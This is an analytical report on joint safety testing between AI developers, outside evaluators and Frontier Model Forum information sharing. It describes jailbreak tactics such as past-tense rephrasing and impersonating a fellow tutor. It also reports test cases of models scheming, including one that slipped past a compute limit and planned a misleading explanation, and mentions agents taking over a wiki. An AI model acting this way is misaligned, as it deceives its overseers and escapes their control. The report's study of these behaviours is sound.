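The main auditor also used a text format designed for Claude and unfamiliar to GPT-4o and o3. Those models made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations, often by writing that they would use a tool and then stopping. Bowman and colleagues doubt that this changed the misuse or sycophancy results much. They published no auditor scores for deception or self-preservation, because the auditor often failed to set up the complicated scenarios properly and the judge had trouble following them.

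### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI ran four families of tests:

| Family | What the tests measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model obeys its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores at protecting a password, and the Claude models slightly beat o3 when instructions conflicted |
| Jailbreaking | Whether a model resists attempts to talk it out of its rules | o3 and o4-mini generally did better than the Claude models |
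| Hallucination | Whether a model invents facts when it cannot look anything up | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming | Whether a model lies, cheats or sabotages its work when that would help it reach a goal | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Claude did well in OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions, but OpenAI cautions that Claude may have other weaknesses that the tests missed. Human testers had found the attacks used in the tests by probing OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word against Claude.

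For the main jailbreaking test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in roughly 20 ways. Putting the question in the past tense worked best on Claude. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both explained which tactics for promoting racism had been effective historically, while o3 and o4-mini resisted that prompt. Claude's overall score was somewhat lower than o3's, but OpenAI's researchers read many of the recorded failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord wanted to keep out disabled people and families with babies without breaking the law. Opus 4 told him to apply the same financial criteria to everyone, and the grader marked this as a failure.

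In a second jailbreaking test, each model played a maths tutor who must not reveal the answer. The most successful prompt, a calm message from someone posing as a fellow tutor who wanted to evaluate the teaching, fooled all but one of the models. OpenAI was surprised that Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better here than Opus 4 with reasoning on.

Which model did better on the hallucination tests depends on whether one prefers more correct answers or fewer false ones. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also invented more. On a second set of factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models, so the models differed mainly in how often they guessed.

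OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research had built 13 simulated workplaces to test for scheming, and each model went through each one 100 times. In one, Opus 4 used a loophole to get around a fixed limit on computing power. When confronted, it planned an explanation that would avoid admitting what it had done. Average scheming rates hardly differed between the two companies' models, and within each company's range, reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test, so they might have behaved differently if they had thought it was real.

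### Why the scores are hard to compare

The two reports are not directly comparable, because Anthropic ran the Claude models without extended reasoning in its main auditing experiment, while OpenAI left it on for most of its tests. Both companies say they were not aiming for exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models much better than its partner's.

Government testers had already found how much such details matter. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested Llama 3.1 405B in a joint pilot. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their results on a standard set of grade-school maths problems differed by more than five percentage points, even though all three showed the model eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step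 reasoning.

The institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer and how long a response could be. After the corrections, Singapore's result rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. On a reading test, where the institutes had deliberately written their prompts differently, the scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%.

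A modest gap between the scores of o3 and Opus 4 could have equally mundane causes. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results, but neither describes checking the other's code to explain an odd score. The institutes could do this easily because they sell no models and used public tests. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, and sharing code would mean revealing some of the testing methods that each had developed privately.

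The institutes also had an easier subject, because they chose public tests on which they knew that models already scored close to the maximum. They wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama. They then repeated the exercise on harder questions. The second round examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates it to February 2025. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a third round in July, which tested AI agents that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. According to UK AISI, the best pass rate for any language was about 57% with agents, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise with conversations, although the models and topics had also changed.

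### What the exercise cost and what it taught

OpenAI found the tests "overall straightforward to run", while Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic write that direct coordination "demands substantial logistical investment". Neither company gives a figure for staff time or money.

The design of the tests may explain the difference. Several of OpenAI's tests used fixed prompts that a program can send to any model, though its scheming tests were more elaborate and needed 1,300 runs per model. Anthropic's main auditor had to improvise a fictional setting in each conversation, which the team calls the most labour-intensive part of its work. Its second auditor ran 300 investigations of about half an hour each, or roughly 150 hours in total. Computers did most of this work, so the people probably spent their time adapting software and reading transcripts.

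OpenAI says that Anthropic's tests mostly found weaknesses it was already working on and confirmed its own finding that reasoning models tend to be safer. It also valued seeing its models in situations it had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing. In one test, GPT-4.1 was running a city's water supply during a drought, discovered that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums, and emailed journalists about it. All six models occasionally did something similar, Opus 4 slightly more than the rest.

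Anthropic's team says it learned about limitations in Claude and found many ways to improve its own tests. Neither company names a fix it made because of the other's results. Both report that their newer models improved in some of the same areas. OpenAI credits its own research for the progress in GPT-5, while Anthropic does not say what caused the improvements in Claude Opus 4.1.

The two companies also differ on what should come next. OpenAI suggested that shared testing software would make future rounds easier and that government institutes could help with it. Bowman and colleagues were pleased with the precedent but expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought that publishing tests would reach more developers with less effort, and Anthropic was already releasing several of its own. If the main benefit of joint testing is access to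 another company's tests, a developer can get much of that benefit by downloading published ones, without having to negotiate.

The pilot gave each company some information about its partner, which publication cannot provide. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's models had done as well as or better than its own on most of its measures, and OpenAI looked for and found grading errors that had counted against Claude. A company that wanted to use the exercise for marketing would have done neither. But each company knew that its rival was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. An outsider cannot tell how much of the fairness came from scientific honesty and how much from this incentive.

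### An unequal exchange with little at stake

OpenAI saw more of Claude than Anthropic saw of OpenAI's models, although the terms look symmetrical. OpenAI's report quotes the reasoning that Claude wrote before answering. Its researchers could therefore see that Opus 4 often avoided words connected with deception even while planning a misleading reply, whereas o3 usually stated that it was going to lie. Anthropic had no comparable view of o3's reasoning. The imbalance probably came from what each API normally showed customers rather than from hard bargaining. It could still matter to a firm worried about distillation, because a model's written reasoning is useful for training other models.

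Anthropic got to examine four of OpenAI's models, while OpenAI examined two of Anthropic's. Anthropic also revealed few secrets about its methods, because it already planned to publish many of them.

Neither company gave the other access to model weights, training data, internal systems or unreleased models. GPT-5 was not available to Anthropic during the testing period, although OpenAI launched it only weeks later. OpenAI had been willing to give government testers earlier access. According to NIST, the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model and gave the company their findings before the model's release in December 2024. Sharing an unreleased model with a competitor is more awkward, because the competitor would learn about upcoming releases and could adjust its own plans.

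Every model tested was already on sale, so no result could delay a launch. If Anthropic had found a serious flaw in GPT-5 a week before its release, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to delay on a rival's advice, and might reasonably have wondered whether the rival was exaggerating. Anthropic would have had to decide what to do if OpenAI went ahead. The pilot also produced no really damaging result, as Anthropic found no model from either company to be "egregiously misaligned". Both companies behaved well when they had little to lose, but the laboratory experiments on starting small suggest that this is weak evidence of how they would behave with more at stake.

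### The dispute over access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, after the testing had ended but before the reports appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), it did so because OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in their work on GPT-5. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from reverse-engineering its models or using them to develop competing products.

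The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* summarises WIRED's reporting that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing and how the models handled subjects such as self-harm and defamation. OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, called this standard practice in the industry. Notebookcheck reports that she also called Anthropic's decision to block access disappointing and pointed out that OpenAI's API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

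That exception is hard to apply because Anthropic can't tell from its API traffic whether OpenAI is evaluating safety or doing product research. OpenAI could send Claude a hundred prompts about self-harm and tell Anthropic which answers were dangerous, but it could also use those answers to make GPT-5 better than Claude. Two companies that want to test each other's models regularly therefore need to agree on who may run the tests and what happens to the outputs afterwards. The 2025 reports do not describe any such rules.

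The companies still went ahead with the joint publication 26 days after the quarrel, and each thanked the other's researchers by name or as a group. This suggests that the safety teams could keep a limited project separate from a commercial dispute. But they had already collected their data by the time of the quarrel, so losing API access no longer threatened the project. A cut-off in mid-June would have shown much more about how far either company would go to protect it.

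OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a second round of tests by September 2026. OpenAI continued to promote other forms of outside testing, and in November 2025 its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) set out its approach to assessments by independent third parties. After finishing the trial with Anthropic, OpenAI began negotiating a contract with the company for further tests.

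## The cross-testing contract of 2026 and the talks with outside evaluators

On 21 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. The story relied on one unnamed person, according to 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, a summary on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. The proposed terms provided for API access, banned each company from keeping the other's data, and excluded unreleased models. Neither company's spokesperson commented on the report.

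### What became of the contract

News outlets disagreed about whether the talks were still going on. Mint, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems* and Rai wrote that the companies were negotiating, and Rai added that details could still change. 聯合新聞網 placed the discussions earlier in the year and said it was unclear whether the companies had finalised an agreement. On 24 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that they had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", citing the podcast The AI Daily Brief, which was summarising other reporting.

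The Information used the past tense in its headline, writing that the companies "neared" a deal, and its introduction dated the idea to before the security incidents involving OpenAI's technology. Outlets that shortened the story may have introduced the present tense. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, has a headline about current talks, but its text dates them to earlier in the year.

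The companies therefore probably held their main discussions before the summer's break-ins. They may since have dropped the contract, put it aside or signed it without announcing it. The evidence that they dropped it is weak, because Ehsan got the claim secondhand and the fuller summary of the original story leaves the outcome open.

### What might have stood in the way

None of these accounts includes an explanation from inside either company. Ehsan suggests several reasons why such a deal might fail, but they are his own analysis. What follows is also conjecture about what might have made either company hesitate and how much the reported terms would have helped.

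Both companies were concerned about distillation. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that they and Google were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors who extracted results from their models.

The ban on keeping data and the restriction to models already on sale addressed this danger fairly directly. The contract would have added much to the risk only if testers saw something that customers did not, which could have happened if the companies had again relaxed their model-external safeguards, as they did in 2025. The published summaries do not mention whether they did so.

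A strict ban on keeping data would also have made the tests less reliable. OpenAI's researchers found the 2025 grading errors by rereading Claude's recorded answers, which would have been impossible if they had deleted the answers immediately. A workable contract would have to specify how long testers may keep transcripts and whether they may keep their own notes.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because finding a model's weaknesses is the purpose of the tests. Ehsan argues that a company would be revealing its model's abilities, safeguards and failures to a rival. API access would have kept the model's weights and code hidden, and excluding unreleased models would have concealed upcoming products. But a weakness in the current model may persist in the next one, so a tester could still learn something about an unreleased product.

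The tester would also reveal secrets. When OpenAI tests Claude through Anthropic's API, every prompt passes through Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could train Claude to pass those tests without making it much safer in general, and OpenAI would then need new ones. A promise not to keep the other company's data would help if it covered the tester's prompts as well as the model's answers. It is unclear from the summaries whether it did.

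### The cost of a written warning

A week before The Information's story, Elon Musk proposed a more ambitious scheme at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. He wanted his company xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese developers to test each other's models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He admitted the scheme might not be perfect but thought it would make finding problems much more likely.

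Under Musk's proposal, competitors could warn the public about faults that a developer had not fixed. Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) reports his argument that developers would be reluctant to ignore such warnings because they could face civil or criminal claims. If a company released the model anyway, Musk said, "the liability in that case would be enormous".

This gives a company a strong reason to act on a warning, but it may also give its lawyers a reason to avoid receiving one. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm and would cost $3 million to fix. If the harm occurs, the chance that a court makes the company pay for it is 20% without a written warning and 60% with one. The company's expected damages are therefore $2 million without a warning, which is less than the fix would cost, and $6 million with one, which is more.

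A company that has been warned will fix the flaw, because $3 million is less than $6 million. The public is much better off, since the fix removes an expected harm of $10 million. But the company has spent $3 million on a flaw that would have cost it only $2 million on average if its rival had never looked.

The result changes if the accident itself would also cost the company a lot of business. Suppose it would lose $200 million this way, whether or not anyone had warned it. This adds $2 million to its expected loss, so the flaw now costs it $4 million on average even without a warning. The company would then want to find the flaw and spend $3 million to fix it. Fear of liability should therefore deter a company from cross-testing mainly when it expects to escape most of the cost of an accident.

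Ehsan adds that a company agreeing to cross-testing builds up a record of known faults, while a competitor that stays out does not. He concludes that voluntary arrangements may be unstable and that a rule for every developer would remove this difference. He probably overstates the legal safety of staying out, because a plaintiff might ask why a company had refused a test that its competitors accepted.

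The draft contract avoided the situation Musk had in mind, since neither company could warn the other about a model before its release. The companies would still have sent each other written warnings about models already in use, and a company that ignored them would have faced much the same legal risk. None of the reported terms addressed that risk, so liability is the obstacle they did least to reduce.

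Musk told his audience that xAI's rivals had not accepted his proposal. Ehsan reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". This praise did not commit Microsoft to anything.

### Equal access and unequal benefit

The reported terms gave both companies the same access but could not ensure that they benefited equally. According to Infobae, Musk described the two companies' models as very similar in capability, which would have made the exchange fairly even at the time, though a new release could change this within weeks. The company with the better tests would also have given more help than it received.

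OpenAI had shown more interest than Anthropic in further rounds after the 2025 pilot, and it may still have been keener on a contract in 2026. If so, Anthropic would have had less reason to accept an awkward clause to save the deal. The reporting does not show which company, if either, was less keen.

Other developers and the public might also have objected. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies could end up certifying each other, which would raise barriers for smaller competitors without making anyone much safer. OpenAI seems to consider competition law a less likely obstacle. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that its safety talks with rivals needed no antitrust waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

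### Evaluators instead of rivals

An outside evaluator that sells no models cannot use what it learns to improve a competing product. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. He wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's move, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

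These promises were easy to make, and the negotiations that followed strained them. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. One of the two people said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

The companies worried that evaluators might take confidential information to competitors. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But an employee may be less willing to describe a safety problem while a colleague is watching, and an evaluator who can see only one company has nothing to compare it with.

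METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, had tried to address the fear of leaks before these talks. In a February statement on its security, METR (2026) described automatic checks on new logins, escalation of alerts left unresolved for 12 hours, and security tests and audits at least once a year. METR's *Updates* also records that in 2026 attackers stole an API key for public models and, in a later attack, systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a developer would reasonably want to know about both incidents before sharing its secrets.

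Even a perfectly secure evaluator would have to decide what to publish. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can matter for judging a model's risk. For instance, an evaluator might find that a company's monitoring system misses one kind of sabotage. Readers would need some description of the system to judge how serious this is, but the company might consider that description a trade secret.

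Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. This partly confirms the story, since a right of approval is a form of editorial control.

OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. In September it had proposed that companies and assessors agree on scope and access before testing begins, and that assessors disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Reuters saw a contract of a kind the developers already use with some evaluators. It can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's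 consent, so much would depend on who decides what counts as confidential.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters reported that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was removed.

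Anthropic presented this as the highest of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | – |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

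The tiers let Anthropic raise the stakes in steps, much as the principal does in Hua and Watson's model. In the first tier, an evaluator sees little it could leak and cannot publish an unfair report. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

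In the second tier, Anthropic gives up its right to approve reports, before it offers employee-like access. This order makes sense if Anthropic worries more about leaks than about criticism. It also lets an evaluator see how Anthropic uses redactions before the evaluator's staff commit to working inside the company.

The arrangement's weakness is in the first tier, where an evaluator that wants to move up has a reason to write a mild report. Anthropic decides both whether to publish that report and whether to extend the evaluator's access, and readers may never learn what the evaluator left out. A partner can similarly behave well in a small trial to reach the larger stage, but here the public bears much of the loss.

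Before METR reached the top tier, it worked on several smaller projects with Anthropic. For an October 2025 review of a report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, a METR staff member finished three weeks of attacks on parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents they used internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

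In May, METR (2026) concluded that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise Anthropic and still gain access, although METR was already well established and a newcomer might be more cautious about doing so.

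METR can now see far more of Anthropic than OpenAI would have seen under the draft contract. Anthropic has also agreed that METR may publish warnings, which a plaintiff could use as easily as a warning from a rival. Fear of a written record did not stop Anthropic from admitting an outsider in October. If Anthropic did hesitate over the contract with OpenAI, concerns about distillation and trade secrets might explain this better than fear of liability. The comparison is only suggestive, because break-ins and public criticism had increased the pressure on developers since the contract talks.

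### What evaluators asked for

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its own proposals. It wanted developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication of assessments, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms meet at least part of this, since METR can discuss redactions publicly. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This helps, but employees may still want to know whether their managers will find out about these conversations.

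In September, evaluators had published a letter asking, at a minimum, for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A developer can retaliate by suing or dismissing an evaluator, or simply by not inviting the evaluator back.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, acknowledged a version of this problem after they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information.

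METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A developer could therefore affect a report even without the right to veto it.

### Evaluators chosen by the companies they assess

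Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". She argued that without agreed standards, developers control the access evaluators depend on and so have leverage over what evaluators report.

METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for the use of their models. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Losing a developer's goodwill would not bankrupt METR, but it could end the access that makes its assessments valuable.

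Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside large banks. The comparison is imperfect because banks do not choose their examiners, while Anthropic chose METR and decided what it could see. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September includes independent evaluation but does not specify how to conduct it.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected to the comparison for a different reason, arguing in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. He said that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while METR's researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He called the arrangement a pilot and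 said the test would be whether Anthropic admitted more evaluators as its models became more capable.

Very small teams can still do some useful work. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. However, the two could not show that they had found every flaw in the system.

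## The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share information

OpenAI and Anthropic may never have signed their contract for mutual testing, but both had already joined a broader and looser agreement. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the two companies founded with Google and Microsoft, agreed on how to warn each other about attacks on AI models and about the models' dangerous capabilities.

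### From mandate to signature

Axios' *New group to represent AI "frontier model" pioneers* (2023) reported the Forum's launch on 26 July 2023. The founders tasked it with setting up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. The members signed their agreement 20 months later, in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum's staff had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the members' technical experts and lawyers.

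The Forum also tried out information sharing before any company signed the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attempts to misuse its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. These trials carried little risk because the companies were publishing the material anyway. They tested whether the Forum could reach the right people, but not whether a company would share information it preferred to keep private.

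The experts and lawyers limited the agreement to serious risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Only members receive the information, and no member has to contribute any.

The members also limited what a recipient may do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A company that receives a jailbreak may use it to improve its filters, build a safety test or generate artificial training examples that correct a known weakness, but may not use it to improve its model's programming ability. This limit would be hard for the other members to check, like the cross-testing contract's ban on keeping data.

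### Three kinds of information

The agreement's first category is vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone get around a model's safeguards or corrupt the model. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants doctored text where a developer is likely to collect training data.

Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. If Google noticed one group using hundreds of accounts to probe Google's safeguards, it could send the other members the group's IP addresses and a description of its methods.

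The last category is capabilities of concern, which covers what a model can do even when nobody has tampered with it. A developer that finds its new model can carry out most steps of a cyberattack without human help might warn the others that their next models may be able to do the same.

Capabilities are probably the hardest of these to share, because competitors learn how far a developer has got, possibly months before it releases anything. Information about a hostile group, by contrast, concerns an outsider.

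### How a warning would reach another company

Suppose a tester at Microsoft finds text that makes a Microsoft model explain how to build ransomware. Microsoft first decides whether the discovery is serious enough to fall under the agreement and whether to share it. If so, it sends the text through the Forum's confidential channel to the safeguard teams at other companies. Engineers at Meta could then try the text on their own model and, if it worked, train a filter to recognise similar requests.

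The Forum describes no deadline for Microsoft to send the warning and no duty for Meta to act on it or reply. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting its tests. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests. If criminals can work nearly as fast, a warning that lawyers review for two weeks may arrive too late.

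### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

In June 2026, one member of the Forum reported a real jailbreak to another. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against its use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around them and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials. The next day, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model without government approval. Anthropic could not effectively verify its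 users' nationality, so it took Fable 5 offline for everyone that night. It later restored access.

Neither account mentions the Forum's channel, and Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had other ways to reach the company. But the case shows that even a quick warning can leave both companies in trouble if they disagree about what it means. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that other models could produce the same results. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the problem as isolated.

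The agreement might have protected Anthropic better if Anthropic had found the flaw itself and told Amazon, because only members may receive shared information and telling a government is not among the nine permitted uses. But Amazon discovered the flaw on its own, and the Forum's published terms don't restrict what a company does with its own research.

### Rating a jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks used in cyberattacks, which it had worked on with partner companies. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A rating depends on four things:

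- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

A jailbreak that scores 0 on the first point gets an overall rating of 0, whatever its other features. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

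On this scale, the argument over Fable 5 would have been mainly about the first point. The jailbreak would rate 0 if other widely available models could do everything it unlocked. Giving those models the same requests could test this, but the draft does not specify who should run the comparison. Anthropic has an interest in a low rating, while a competitor might prefer a high one. Having only five levels may discourage slight exaggeration, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

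In November 2026 the Forum proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks by the abilities they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS, the standard scale for rating flaws in ordinary software. If members adopt it, engineers who receive several warnings at once will have a better idea of which to read first.

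### What outsiders cannot check

In February 2026, eleven months after the signing, the Forum reported that members had shared information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* adds that the sharing helped it write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum says members shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, but none of its examples is clearly a warning about a new capability.

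The update contains no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members exchanged or how long a typical one took to arrive. It also doesn't show which members contributed. The Forum's statement would still be accurate if one company had supplied nearly all the jailbreaks and the others had only downloaded them. Members may know who contributes, and if so they can share less with a company that never does. In a voluntary scheme, they have no other obvious remedy.

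The Forum could publish some statistics without revealing any secrets, but a simple count of warnings would have drawbacks. In testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, argued that sharing channels should favour useful signals over volume, and warned that important information can get lost in a growing mass of technical detail (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A company judged by the number of its warnings could send dozens of trivial ones. It would be harder to manipulate the median time between discovering a serious flaw and sharing it, or the number of members that contributed at least one serious warning that year.

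### Sharing information about Chinese distillation

More is public about the exchange on distillation that Bloomberg reported in April 2026. According to a reprint of the story, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran the exchange through the Forum and wanted to identify who was responsible for the copying. OpenAI confirmed taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities. According to one person familiar with the findings, US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation cost American developers billions of dollars in profit each year.

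Companies have a strong motive to share information about attempts to copy their models. Someone who wants to copy several models may spread the requests over many accounts at each company, and no company can see the accounts at the others. Suppose an operation targets three companies, and each independently has a 40% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If that company tells the other two, all three can block the operation, and the warning reveals little about the company's own weaknesses.

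A company that finds a fault in its own model gains much less by telling its rivals. It already knows what to repair, so the warning mostly helps the others, who also learn about a weakness they could mention to customers or officials. The company benefits only if they later share warnings in return, or if a disaster at another developer would hurt it too. Sharing news of a common attacker therefore resembles the sharing game, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does, while disclosing one's own faults is often closer to the taking game.

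This is a good reason to expect members to share more readily when their own property is under threat, but there is little public evidence that they do. OpenAI confirmed its part in the exchange on distillation, but it seems to have known for months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki before it disclosed the incident, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026). It may have warned other members privately in the meantime. Anthropic also volunteered the jailbreaks that the Forum used in its early briefings. Developers have more reason to talk to journalists about theft by foreign rivals than about their own mistakes, so publicity is a poor guide to what members share in private.

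Legal doubts may also hold back sharing about distillation more than sharing about faults. Bloomberg's sources said that exchanges about distillation remained limited because companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. Three developers who jointly identify the companies copying them are helping each other against commercial rivals, whereas no competitor loses business when one developer warns another about a jailbreak for biological weapons.

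The agreement lets a company use shared information only for safety and security, which raises a similar question about distillation. Meserole argues that distillation is a security problem because a copied model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the model openly, criminals can use it without any filter. That danger is real, but treating distillation as a security problem also protects the members' profits. When Bloomberg published its story, the three American companies had not shown how much of China's progress depended on copying.

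### Developers and researchers outside the group

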